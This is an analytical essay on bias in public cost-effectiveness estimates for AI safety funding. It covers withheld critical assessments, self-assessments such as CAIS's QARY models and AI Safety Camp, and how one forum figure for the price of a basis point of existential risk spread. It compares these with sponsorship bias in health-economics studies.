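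Mowshowitz is the only person in this group who states a rule for omitting organisations. His 2025 guide for donors gives his full opinion of every organisation it includes. If he thinks an organisation would be a poor use of extra money even within its own field, or expects that his full opinion wouldn't help it, it is "silently not listed". He also removes any organisation that asks. His omission rule is the clearest evidence that opinions are withheld because of what they conclude, since he is describing his own practice. However, his verdicts are levels of confidence, not figures for risk reduction, and even the lowest level is meant as high praise.

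Mowshowitz may have left an organisation off the list because he hadn't heard of it or lacked the time to look into it, rather than because he has a low opinion of it. How much a reader should infer from an absence depends on how thorough he was. Suppose 40 of 100 organisations are good choices, and he lists none of the other 60. If he lists half of the good ones, 80 organisations are absent and 20 of those are good, so absence lowers the chance that an organisation is good from 40% to 25%. If he had time to list only four good ones, 36 of the 96 absent organisations are good, so the chance falls only to 37.5%. Mowshowitz stresses how little time he had, so the real case is closer to the second example, at least for lesser-known groups.

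NunoSempere wrote that he did not use the Long-Term Future Fund as a benchmark because "some unpublished research" had led him to think its record was not great. In this case, we know that the research exists and that it was unfavourable, but he doesn't say why it is unpublished. He was probably not afraid to criticise the fund, since he stated his conclusion publicly and had already published a review of how 24 of its grants had turned out.

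Kwa's private document is even weaker evidence of bias. It doesn't show that Kwa kept it private because of its contents, and outsiders can't tell whether its figures are high or low. Kwa also worked back to its prices from a rough public figure of Linch's, so it may contain less independent evidence than its scope suggests. In 2023 a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, said in Eevee's thread that the organization's quantified work on uncertain areas such as climate and nuclear risk was not ready to publish. Many spreadsheets probably stay private simply because they are unfinished.

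### What it costs to publish criticism

If people withhold unfavourable judgements more than favourable ones, publishing the unfavourable ones should be harder. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have described how hard it was to publish their paper, released at the end of 2021, which argued that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. Cremer wrote that more than twenty people had reviewed it, that she and Kemp had chosen about half of them because they were likely to disagree, and that the released text was version 28. By her account, the two had lost sleep, friends, collaborators and mentors. Some reviewers, often senior scholars, had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear that it would offend funders. Other people thanked the pair privately but asked them to keep that agreement secret.

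This account comes from one side, and Cremer said that she and Kemp did not know whether the fear of funders was justified. William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, responded publicly by offering to fund more critical work. The paper was also published, and it was a critique of methods that involved no withheld estimate of any project's value. Still, the account suggests that criticism can hurt the people who write it, which makes it more plausible that others with similar opinions but less determination kept quiet.

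Some critics publish anonymously to avoid the personal consequences. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, by an anonymous group called Omega, assesses Redwood Research, a nonprofit doing technical safety research. Omega spent at least 50 hours on the assessment. Redwood had received just over $21 million, a third of it to run a shared office, and Omega judged its research output underwhelming for the money. Some of Omega's reviewers had seen Redwood's unpublished work and thought it generally weaker than the published work. Because of this selective publication, an evaluator who counted only the published papers would have underestimated how much research Redwood had done and overestimated its average quality.

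*Against anonymous hit pieces* replied that people should be able to know who is accusing them, and that anonymous attacks are easy to abuse. The objection is reasonable, since readers can't check an anonymous critic for grudges or competing interests. But it leaves critics to either sign their names and risk professional relationships, or stay anonymous and have readers discount the criticism.

*We're building grantmaking.ai* complains that what experienced grantmakers really think stays in private conversations, and promises to publish every application, review and decision in the site's first $1 million grant round. It leaves undecided how the wider database will handle negative comments. One option is to show them only to verified funders. General readers would then see the endorsements but only some of the objections, even though the site's purpose is openness. Any organisation can also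 ask to be left out of the database.

### How much of the silence depends on the result

The number of private estimates is a poor guide to how biased the public ones are. Suppose people finish 160 estimates, half favourable and half unfavourable. They keep three quarters of each kind private because of lack of time, confidentiality or unfinished checks, which leaves 20 favourable and 20 unfavourable. They then withhold half of the remaining unfavourable ones out of courtesy. Readers see 20 favourable estimates and 10 unfavourable ones, so the favourable share is two thirds instead of half. This bias comes from only 10 of the 130 private estimates, the ones withheld because they were unfavourable.

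More than nine in ten of the 130 estimates were private for ordinary reasons, so suppression was not widespread, but the public estimates are not a fair sample.

The ordinary reasons for not making or publishing an estimate don't always affect favourable and unfavourable estimates equally. Courtesy mostly holds back unfavourable ones, to protect people whose work someone has judged poor. Confidentiality can hold back either kind, since a private document may contain an applicant's failings or the details of a promising but sensitive plan. Lack of time could also prevent either kind, since an evaluator may drop a project that looks hopeless or see no need to analyse one that everybody already intends to fund.

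Not all unfavourable assessments are withheld. Sempere published his doubts about ALLFED's model. He also sorted the researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk by whether he thought their work valuable, placing about 5 in a favourable group, 4 in an uncertain one and 14 in an unfavourable one. He included commenters' remark that this was "almost unfairly subjective". Omega published its verdict on Redwood, and Manifund's YouTube study gave low scores to channels it named.

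Giving What We Can's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023) contains several more examples. Giving What We Can declined to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations, and disclosed that it had abandoned a review of the Happier Lives Institute because finishing it would not be worthwhile. It also told the Long-Term Future Fund to record more and better reasoning for its grants. The outright refusal concerned animal charities, however. Giving What We Can recommended both of the funds it examined that support AI safety, and said it had found no clear reason to prefer one to the other.

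More recently, *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, published in August 2026, reported AI-generated forecasts for 18 open funding proposals in AI safety. The forecasts compare the chance of a chosen result with and without a donor's money, so they estimate counterfactual impact on a proxy. For one journalism project, the chosen result was that official government proceedings would cite work the project supported. The forecast chance was 78% if the donor gave nothing and 81% if the donor gave the full $171,000. The author published this estimate even though a gain of three percentage points is unlikely to attract donors.

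The author works for the company that makes the forecasting tool, and so had a reason to publish a full set of results. The forecasts came from automated web research, without contact with the applicants, and the author warned that they were not verdicts on anyone's work. The author left out proposals, such as community spaces, that didn't suit the chosen kind of outcome. Still, publishing a low estimate may be easier for a forecaster with no working relationship to protect than for a grantmaker who will meet the applicant at conferences.

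These cases show that unfavourable assessments are sometimes published, but they can't show that an unfavourable assessment is as likely to be published as a favourable one. A dozen published criticisms would be reassuring if people had written fifteen, but much less so if they had written two hundred.

The supply of independent assessments may also be falling. In its 2025 evaluations of evaluators, Giving What We Can named the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's fund, which it had last examined in 2023, among its next priorities. Both AI-related funds are now closing, so readers will never see a second evaluation of either, for a reason unrelated to what it would have found. Giving What We Can explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it approached eight potential evaluators and would have preferred to complete several evaluations in this area in 2026. Its *Risks and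 Resilience Fund* page describes only one, of Longview's work on nuclear weapons policy.

No one has counted the unpublished estimates. The examples here are known only because someone mentioned them, and people are more likely to mention a document that is interesting or a practice that annoys them. For verdicts on named organisations, the evidence from Linch, Mowshowitz and Townsend suggests that the missing ones tend to be critical. For numerical estimates of how much a piece of work reduces AI risk, no one has shown whether the missing ones tend to be higher or lower than the published ones. The share of finished estimates that become public is also unknown, so worst-case limits on the bias cannot yet be calculated.

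## Estimates made by or for organisations that are raising money

Several of the most detailed public estimates in AI safety come from the organisation that did the work or from someone who funds it. Independent evaluators are scarce, so a donor may have little else to go on. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the MATS training programme, wrote on Manifund that he knew of very little public impact analysis of AI safety organisations and wanted more. He funded only part of a project to produce some because he had a conflict of interest, as he helps to run or advise several organisations in the field.

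### Choices before and after the result

An organisation can estimate its own impact, commission an estimate, or do neither. If it goes ahead, it chooses which programmes to include, what unit to count in and what to compare the result with. It then decides whether to publish the result, and whether to do so before its next appeal for money. An organisation can make all of these choices in good faith and still produce a flattering record of its impact.

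Suppose ten organisations do similar work, and ranking them by three reasonable units gives three unrelated orders. An average organisation has a 30% chance of being in the top three on any one unit, but a 66% chance on at least one. If each organisation reports the unit that suits it best, about two thirds can truthfully tell donors that they ranked in the top three.

A funding round adds a reason to keep a poor result private. Suppose 100 organisations are about to ask for money, and 20 of them commission an estimate. Ten of the 20 get a disappointing result and don't publish it. Donors then see ten organisations with good estimates and 90 with none. Only ten of those 90 are withholding a bad estimate, so donors can't reasonably penalise an organisation for not publishing one, and an organisation loses almost nothing by withholding a bad result.

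### The Center for AI Safety's models

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that does research and runs training programmes, published the most detailed example, a set of models it had commissioned to help it choose between field-building programmes. These programmes bring people into AI safety research or move existing researchers towards it. To avoid strong assumptions about how research lowers risk, the modellers counted quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead of basis points. QARYs assign no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists.

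One QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability among machine-learning researchers, done now and at peak productivity. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI models hold up against inputs designed to fool them. Everything else gets a weight relative to that standard. A professor counts as ten scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of one. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the formula as an integral over a 60-year career, which amounts to:

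QARYs per participant = role × ability × total over the career of (research time × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of still working in AI)

The modellers calculated this with and without the programme, took the difference for all participants, and divided by the cost in millions of dollars.

Their simplest example is a $200,000 programme for ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working for 58 years. The programme would lead those who do to work on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs each, 11.6 in total, or 58 per $1 million. Modelling the real programmes requires many more inputs, which can change the result a lot. The estimate for undergraduate research stipends fell from 18,000 QARYs per $1 million to 340 once the modellers allowed for productivity, people leaving the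 field and the lower value of later research.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at the same conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge (a prize) | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Hypothetical: fund a scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
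| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Hypothetical: fund a PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| CAIS summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The two hypothetical rows are baselines for judging the other programmes. The imaginary scientist has ten times the average ability and moves from irrelevant work to research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model. CAIS rated trojans research ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. It assumed that making AI systems averse to power, the topic of a hypothetical prize, was 100 times as relevant. If the imaginary scientist had worked on that topic, the baseline would have been 1,700 QARYs per $1 million instead of 170, and only the workshop and the social would have scored higher.

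The social's very high score depends on an effect that would be very hard to observe. The event cost about $15 per person, so roughly 350 people came, and the whole benefit is a slight shift in what they worked on afterwards. Even the largest long-term shift that CAIS assumed for any of its conference programmes equals about one participant in a hundred moving from irrelevant work to trojans research. For the social, that would be three or four people. The score also depends on the weight given to professors. When the modellers added weights for different roles, the social's score more than doubled, while the score of the Trojan Detection Challenge, which attracted more engineers, fell by about 60%. CAIS did not take the ranking literally. It pointed out that socials are hard to scale up, and kept workshops and prizes in its plans.

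The modellers warned that most of the inputs were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought", which they had then adjusted to fit together and to reconcile the views of CAIS staff and outside practitioners. They wanted the models to support decisions without determining them, and said that CAIS did not necessarily endorse every number.

CAIS also published an estimate that its own summer course did worse than paying a PhD student. This is some evidence that organisations do not release only good news about themselves. But CAIS had already replaced the course with one that it expected to be more cost-effective, so the low figure put no future funding at risk. The Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day programme, scored lowest of all. Its key organisers had not discussed the inputs with the modellers, and the QARY does not measure the programme's aims beyond technical safety research.

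The three programmes for professionals, all CAIS's own, beat both baselines. This may be because they were good programmes, but CAIS staff also helped set the relevance weights, and CAIS presumably designed its programmes around the same views about which research matters. An organisation that acts consistently on its beliefs will tend to score well in a unit based on those beliefs, even if its calculations are correct and it withholds nothing.

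The time discount affects the comparison between students and professionals more than any other input. CAIS assumed that research done a year from now is worth 20% less than research done today, because young research fields grow quickly and early work does more to shape them. Others think that safety research will become more useful once there are more advanced AI models to study, and might value research 20% more for each year later it is done. For research eight years away, about when a student entering the third year of university would finish a PhD, the two assumptions give values that differ by a factor of 26.

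### AI Safety Camp and ten assumed years

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams with a mentor for a few weeks of research. Its organisers commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its impact. Arb declined to say what the work had cost when a reader asked. It disclosed that both of its directors had attended the camp, and that they and the camp's organisers had been invited to comment on a draft. The investigator, who worked independently of them, had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed.

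Arb looked up the 101 people who had attended three online camps. Excluding camp projects, 21 of them had published on AI or AI safety for the first time afterwards. After removing those with earlier research experience, Arb judged that eight of the 101 (7.9%) had plausibly changed direction. Of 249 former participants, 24 also answered a survey by Arb, and four of those (17%) called the camp pivotal. If nobody who didn't answer was affected, the figure falls to 1.6%. Arb sensibly put most weight on the publication records, since they covered everyone at those camps, and settled on a range of 5% to 10%. One of Arb's directors was among those who called the camp pivotal, and the assessment presents him as a typical researcher produced by the camp.

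On Arb's figures, a camp for 100 people costs $60,000 to $300,000, so each new researcher costs $6,000 to $60,000. Arb gave the two middle estimates, $12,000 and $30,000, in its summary. The 1.6% rate would have put the cost per researcher at $37,000 to $187,000, though that rate is surely too pessimistic.

When a reader pointed to the CAIS models, the investigator converted the result by assuming that each new researcher would contribute ten QARYs:

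10 QARYs ÷ $30,000 ≈ 333 QARYs per $1 million

The investigator thought this was close to CAIS's figure for its summer course, but it was more than 17 times as high and was instead close to the figure for undergraduate stipends. Another commenter objected that 333 was much too optimistic. The investigator lowered it to 75 by applying CAIS's 20% discount, which reduces ten years of research to about four and a half, and by assuming that only half of the new researchers would become scientists and ignoring the engineers. The investigator added that a three-year delay before the research began would halve the figure to about 38. The camp would then be about twice as cost-effective as the summer course and roughly as cost-effective as paying a PhD student.

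The converted score fell almost ninefold during this exchange, while the cost per researcher stayed at $30,000. A camp that wanted to impress donors could have quoted the first score, 333, citing an independent assessor and a published unit. There is no sign that the organisers did so, and the correction is in the same comment thread, but a reader who saw only the first calculation would have no reason to doubt it.

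The camp's result also depends on the comparison chosen. Arb compared the camp's cost per new researcher with the $53,000 a year that the Long-Term Future Fund typically pays people to retrain for AI safety, and the camp looked cheap. But new researchers also need salaries. Arb estimated that supporting one with a grant costs about $80,000 a year, and acknowledged that the camp is a much better deal for a funder if a university, company or government pays the researcher afterwards.

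### A funder ranks the channels in its own field

Manifund's YouTube ranking was only partly independent. Chen introduced it in Manifund's newsletter, where he wrote that he wanted better estimates of the impact of work Manifund funds, and that Manifund might do more with video, such as running a fellowship for creators. His co-author, Marcus Abramovitch, is a Manifund regrantor, which means Manifund gives him a budget to distribute. The donations Manifund lists for him include $5,000 for a documentary on AI risk and $5,000 for a project to measure the cost-effectiveness of AI safety content.

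The creators had ties to Manifund and to each other. In the weeks before the ranking came out, Trazzi was raising money on Manifund for his short videos. Drew Spartz, whose channel AI Species came near the top, had given that project $2,000 and debated it with Abramovitch on its page. In such a small field, a knowledgeable assessor with no connections would be hard to find. Trazzi doesn't seem to have benefited from his connections, since his short videos scored far below the good channels.

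Creators supplied much of the data, and two of the corrections they made before publication lowered their own channels' scores. Abramovitch had assumed that viewers watched half of each AI Species video, but Spartz told him that 30% to 35% was more realistic. Abramovitch had also estimated that Rational Animations had spent about $3.5 million, and its staff told him that the figure was $4.4 million.

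The most prominent corrections after publication went the other way. Besides Trazzi's, one came from Robert Miles, probably the best-known creator in the field, who calculated that the study had underestimated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. The study put his costs at $1 million, although he had received about $300,000 in grants, and it left out his many appearances on another channel. Chen replied that the $1 million was meant to include income Miles had given up. In the comments on his study with Chen, Abramovitch wrote that creators generally wanted the analysis done in ways that would improve their numbers, which he attributed partly to human nature. He refused to credit expected growth because every creator would argue for their own.

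This can bias a study even if every correction is right. Suppose a first draft contains ten errors that lower the channels' scores and ten that raise them. If the creators report only the first ten and the evaluator corrects them, the final scores will be too high. Competitors can supply some of the missing corrections. Trazzi pointed out that the study had credited the podcast of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, with the 17 million views of the institute's whole channel, when the podcast had about 1 million.

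The ranking also depends heavily on the unit. When Dickens recalculated it from the study's original data using views per dollar, Trazzi's short videos came first with 217, six times the score of the next channel. They came fifth when Dickens used the geometric mean of views and viewing time. Another commenter, Jeff Kaufman, noted that the study's finding against short videos followed almost directly from counting minutes. Trazzi later argued for counting what viewers do, citing a Siliconversations video that led to more than 2,000 emails to politicians from at most 80,000 views. The host of Doom Debates, which came last on all of Dickens's measures, preferred to include the chance that his show would become a major influence. Each creator's argument was reasonable and favoured the sort of work that creator did or admired.

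Abramovitch and Austin's estimates gave other organisations a benchmark to compare themselves with. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to inform the public mainly through newspapers and magazines, replied with a figure of 254 minutes per dollar, in the same range as the good video channels. He acknowledged that his view counts came mostly from circulation figures and were probably too high. An organisation with a much lower figure, such as 25, would have had less reason to join the discussion.

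### Impact claims in appeals for money

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong and a conference centre in Berkeley, needed about $2 million to get through 2026. In its appeal at the end of 2025, it said it was probably the best way for donors to turn money into a good future for humanity. As evidence, it said that most people who had thought seriously about existential risk and had evaluated Lightcone considered it highly cost-effective, including every institution that had funded it.

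An institution that gave Lightcone a grant usually judged it worth funding at the time. Agreement among past funders is weaker evidence than it seems, because the group excludes institutions that considered Lightcone and declined. Several past funders had since reduced or stopped their support. Lightcone attributed this to political and institutional constraints, which may be correct but is hard for a small donor to check. It did list the public evaluations it could find and asked readers to add any it had missed.

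The appeal gives no figure for risk reduction. It gives shares of credit for particular projects: about 30% for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress whose website Lightcone built, and about 7% for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, for which it did the website and marketing materials. For *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the Democratic Party in the United States, Lightcone guessed that its website had increased the impact by 60% to 70%, and claimed a 35% share. (An increase of that size would mean that 38% to 41% of the final impact depended on the website, so Lightcone was slightly modest here.)

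Shares of credit are different from counterfactual impact. If a project needs both a writer and a designer, and nobody could replace either, each could claim 100% of the result as their counterfactual impact, and a donor who added the claims would count the project twice. Shares that add up to 100% avoid this, but they don't measure what would have happened without Lightcone. A donor also has to multiply them by the value of the project, which for *AI 2027* might not be positive. Lightcone guessed that the attention had done good, but conceded that this was far from obvious.

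In 2026, Manifund put a dollar value on its results in *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever*. Much of its case rests on $143,000 that four regrantors gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research organisation. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund treated the early grant like a stake in a start-up and calculated that it had grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on all its regranting.

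If the most successful grant was worth $7.6 million and the others did no harm, the whole programme was worth at least that much, so choosing that grant is less of a problem than it might seem. The valuation is weaker because it reflects what a later funder, Coefficient Giving, was willing to pay. If Coefficient Giving was too generous, Manifund's figure is too high as well. Timaeus might also have found its initial funding elsewhere. Donors to the next round also need to know how likely another such success is, which is difficult to judge from a single case.

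80,000 Hours was more cautious about its own videos, guessing that an hour of viewing was worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading its website. Even at a three-hundredth, the videos' cost per adjusted hour compared well with that of other programmes it considers worthwhile. Because this conclusion holds at the pessimistic end of a hundredfold range, it is much harder to dismiss than one based on a single guess, although 80,000 Hours also chose the programmes used for comparison.

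### What sponsorship does in health economics

These cases are too few and too different to show how much a stake in the answer changes an estimate. Health economists, by contrast, have thousands of analyses to compare. Health services and insurers often want to know a drug's cost per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life weighted for health) before they pay for it, and the manufacturer often pays for the calculation.

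*Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis* (Xie and Zhou, 2022) compared 8,192 published analyses, 2,437 of them sponsored by industry. Among the sponsored analyses, 78.1% reported a cost below $50,000 per quality-adjusted life year, against 65.4% of the others. When the treatment was both more effective and more expensive than the alternative, the sponsored analyses reported a cost per quality-adjusted life year that was 33% lower, after adjustment for disease and study design.

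Withholding unfavourable analyses could explain the whole difference in those percentages. If companies got favourable results as often as everyone else but left 47% of their unfavourable analyses unpublished, 78.1% of their published analyses would be favourable, and about 470 sponsored analyses would be missing. But analysts could produce the same gap without withholding anything, by choosing assumptions that moved 13 in every 100 results below $50,000. Companies might also have had better products, or might have paid for an analysis only when they expected a favourable result. Counting favourable results in published papers can't distinguish between these explanations.

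Modelling choices may partly explain why sponsored analyses report lower figures. Xie and Zhou found that, among analyses based on economic models, sponsored ones had about twice the odds of reporting a figure below $50,000. They found no clear difference among analyses based on a clinical trial. An economic model usually leaves more assumptions to the analyst, so favourable modelling would produce this pattern. But only 860 analyses were based on trials, so Xie and Zhou could have missed a moderate difference.

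*When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* (Catalá-López, Sanfélix-Gimeno and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 75 studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. None of the 54 conclusions in industry-sponsored studies was unfavourable or neutral, compared with 13 of 35 in the other studies. Better products are a less likely explanation for this difference because all the studies concerned the same type of drug. The difference was greatest for people who did not yet have heart disease, for whom the benefit of statins is more disputed.

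The statin studies also show that a sponsor can leave a favourable impression without hiding unfavourable numbers. For people without heart disease, 38% of the cost estimates in sponsored studies were above $50,000 per year of life gained, yet all 24 conclusions were favourable. Some of those estimates were for subgroups of patients, so a favourable conclusion could still be reasonable overall. But someone who read only the conclusions would not have known about the high estimates.

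A sponsor can also influence the type of analysis before there is a result. *Industry-sponsored economic studies in oncology vs studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations* examined 150 studies of cancer care and found that industry-sponsored ones were 2.56 times as likely to be cost-minimisation analyses. These assume that the treatments work equally well and compare only their costs, which suits a company whose product is cheaper but no more effective. In AI safety, the choice between QARYs, viewer-minutes and views has a similar effect, because it determines which differences between programmes can affect the estimate.

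It would be a mistake to apply the 33% from health economics to AI safety. Drug analysts work with trial results and known prices, and the agencies that read their work publish guidelines on how to do it. Even with those constraints, sponsored results are noticeably more favourable. People who make AI safety estimates have far more freedom, as the ninefold fall in AI Safety Camp's score shows, so an interest in the result could have a much larger effect, though no one has measured it.

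### Why a self-assessment can still be worth reading

Organisations know things about themselves that outsiders have to guess. Abramovitch's figures for AI Species and Rational Animations improved because the people running the channels told him what viewers watched and what the work had cost. By contrast, CAIS had no obvious reason to treat the Atlas Fellowship unfairly, but modellers who had not discussed the inputs with the fellowship's key organisers gave it the lowest score in the table. A donor who ignored every estimate from an interested party would lose most of the field's best data and would also miss CAIS's poor result for its own course.

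Funders also know when a post is meant to raise money, and can discount its claims. This works if all organisations exaggerate by a similar factor. If they don't, applying the same discount to every estimate leaves the ranking unchanged and puts honest organisations at a disadvantage. Suppose two programmes each produce 100 QARYs per $1 million, but one reports 100 and the other reports 300. A funder who halves both figures will credit them with 50 and 150, and will still choose the one that exaggerated.

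An experienced funder can learn more from an estimate by changing the model's inputs. CAIS released its code and parameters, so anyone who doubts that a professor is worth ten scientists, or prefers a different time discount, can substitute another number and see how the ranking changes. Lightcone's appeal is much harder to adjust because its shares of credit are single guesses with no calculation behind them. Small donors rarely have time to rebuild a spreadsheet, so they mostly have to rely on the headline figure in either case.

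## How one rough figure comes to be repeated

Many donors never see the post or spreadsheet behind a figure. They meet it in someone else's post, and that writer may have dropped a caveat, changed the unit or averaged it with answers to a different question. The best-documented case in this field began in November 2021, when Linch Zhang asked on the effective altruism forum how much the movement should pay to lower existential risk by one basis point. (Zhang is the Linch who later wrote about the Long-Term Future Fund's rejected applications.)

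Zhang also offered an answer, calling it "very fragile". At about $100 million per basis point, Zhang would fund a project if the estimate behind it was robust. At $300 million, Zhang leaned towards funding urgent projects but wanted more research on the others. At $1 billion, Zhang leaned weakly against funding for the time being. People now shorten this to "$100 million to $1 billion per basis point", which omits that Zhang leaned against funding at the upper end.

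When a reader asked about the method, Zhang described one project but would not name it. People had gone from rejecting the project to supporting it within a few years, without much new evidence. Zhang worked back from that project to get the figure, adjusting for a possible personal bias towards it and for the money the movement might have later. The figure was therefore based mainly on what people were willing to fund, and Zhang did not measure how much risk the money removed.

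Other people answered in the same thread, by very different methods:

| Answer from | Cost or value per basis point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Zach Stein-Perlman | $50 million | Intuition, tested by imagining the money taken away |
| William Kiely | $34 million to $340 million | Another person's opinion of a fund |
| Simon Skade | $154 million | A guess at how much risk would rise if the movement lost $2 billion |
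| Oliver Habryka | $1 billion | "Very rough gut estimate" |
| Kirsten Horton | $3.5 billion | Seven billion people at $5,000 per life saved |
| Open Philanthropy, from a podcast interview | $20 billion | A deliberately cautious figure for pandemic research |
| Nuño Sempere | $70 billion or more | Present and future lives, with future ones discounted |

Kiely announced that he was using a wrong method on purpose. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had said he expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. Kiely assumed that this was right, that the health fund saved a life for $4,250, and that one basis point of extinction risk was equivalent to 800,000 of the world's eight billion lives:

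$4,250 × 800,000 ÷ (10 to 100) = $34 million to $340 million

If Todd had said 5 to 50 times, both ends of Kiely's range would have doubled. Kiely ended by repeating that this was not the right way to work out the cost.

Stein-Perlman's answer depended on how he framed the question. He first asked how much money he would be comfortable saying could reduce risk by a basis point, and settled on $50 million, if well directed. Then he imagined taking money from existing work in exchange for that reduction, and his figure fell to $25 million, or $50 million of typical funding. He suspected that other people's answers were too high for the same reason.

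### From a forum thread to a standard

By September 2022, Vasco Grilo had collected six figures in *Longterm cost-effectiveness of Founders Pledge's Climate Change Fund* (Grilo, 2022), five from the thread and one from a private message. He expressed them as basis points per $1 billion, so a higher number meant a stricter standard. The median was 2.17, or about $460 million per basis point.

To calculate a median, Grilo had to turn each answer into one number. He used $300 million for Zhang and $100 million for Kiely. He left out Horton and Sempere because they seemed to have set their standards lower than they really believed, but he kept Open Philanthropy's $20 billion, which was also meant to be cautious. The median would have been $300 million if he had left out all three, and $1 billion if he had kept them. The result also depended on the unit, since averaging the two middle answers,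 $300 million and $1 billion, in dollars gives $650 million instead of $460 million.

A rough figure was good enough for Grilo's conclusion, because he estimated that the climate fund removed 0.64 basis points per $1 billion, which is less than all these versions of the median.

In July 2023 SoGive expanded Grilo's table, restoring Sempere's answer and adding Stein-Perlman's. The median of the central estimates, which included Kiely's deliberately wrong answer, was now $1 billion. SoGive converted this to £750 million per basis point and proposed it as a tentative "Longtermist Gold Standard", a threshold for selecting charities.

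SoGive disclosed the weakness of its sources. It quoted Kiely's description of his method and reproduced a note that Zhang had added to the original question in September 2022. In that note, Zhang called the numbers off-the-cuff, thought there were now more reasons to raise them than to lower them, and warned that too much secondary writing based on them would probably cause information cascades. SoGive added that the estimates were not robust enough for the most important decisions and recommended a proper survey. It still reused the number to propose the threshold.

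The money available had also changed. In 2021 people in the thread assumed the movement had around $50 billion. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind much of the expected funding, collapsed in November 2022. SoGive was still using the 2021 answers, but a price that made sense for a movement with plenty of money may be far too high for a poorer one.

Grilo later reused his median in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (2024), where it appears as a reduction in extinction risk of 2.17 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure was originally a minimum standard for funding, not an effect of spending. Zhang had also asked respondents about existential risk, which is broader than extinction, and Grilo assumed they would have given similar figures for either. He used the number only to illustrate an argument he rejects, so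 his own case doesn't depend on it. A reader who copied the number alone couldn't tell that it began as a set of prices.

### How many opinions there were

In an information cascade, people adopt a figure because others did, without adding evidence of their own. Suppose one person estimates $100 million per basis point, and a second, who has no view, repeats it. A third privately estimates $20 million, but she gives all three figures equal weight and reports $73 million. If she had known that the second person was copying, she would have reported $60 million. Later readers see $100 million, $100 million and $73 million, and don't learn that her own estimate was $20 million.

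In the original thread, people mostly used different methods, and several disagreed with Zhang. People copied Zhang's figure later. Kwa's private document, for example, starts from it.

Still, the answers in the thread were not fully independent. People could read Zhang's figures before giving their own, and Stein-Perlman compared his answer with Zhang's. The answers also had sources in common. Zhang started from what people were willing to fund, Habryka was a grantmaker, and Kiely started from Todd's opinion of a fund's grants. If funders were too optimistic about their grants, all three answers would tend to be wrong in the same direction.

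One reader worried about a simpler form of double counting. Zhang had mentioned that a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund had privately given similar numbers, and the reader asked whether this was Habryka, who had since answered in public. If so, one person's view would have looked like two confirmations of Zhang's figure. The grantmaker was not Habryka, but even two different people at the same fund may have formed their views from the same applications and conversations.

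Statisticians can express the loss as an effective number of opinions. If n people are equally reliable and the average correlation between their errors is r, their mean is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent people. With Grilo's six figures and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 1.7. A thousand people with the same correlation would be worth only 2. Nobody knows the real correlation here, but 0.5 would not be surprising for people who read the same forum and know the same funders.

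Shared errors also make a group look more accurate than it is, because they don't widen the spread of its answers. Zhang took some comfort in others having independently reached similar numbers. One of them, a friend, had divided the movement's total funds by the remaining risk and adjusted for the last dollar achieving less than the average one. Because this method is different, it is better support than another grantmaker's intuition. But with $50 billion and a one-in-six risk, both figures that people used in the thread, the division gives $30 million per basis point. If the friend started from similar figures, the adjustment must have been large.

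The thread is reasonable evidence that some well-informed people in 2021 would have accepted prices in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but it contains almost no evidence about how much risk that money would have removed.

### What a basis point is worth and what it costs

Sempere's own answer of $70 billion was 700 times Zhang's lowest figure, mainly because he was answering a different question. In his later review for SoGive, NunoSempere separated three questions that people had been mixing together. Applied to one basis point, or 800,000 lives, they give:

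| Question | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|
| What are the lives worth, at $10 million each? | $8 trillion |
| What would it cost to save as many lives through global health charities, at $5,000 each? | $4 billion |
| What does a basis point cost through AI safety research, on Sempere's median estimate? | $27 million |

The largest of the three figures is 300,000 times the smallest, but all three could be correct. Sempere explained the difference using the example of headphones. He estimated that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him in better mental health and more productive work, but he would not pay that much because excellent ones cost less than $500.

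A donor choosing between global health and existential risk needs the middle figure, while one who has already chosen existential risk needs the lowest available price. Sempere suspected "substantial confusion on this topic, leading to inflated valuations of longtermist projects". His diagnosis is plausible, but he did not measure the effect or name anyone who had made a bad grant because of the confusion.

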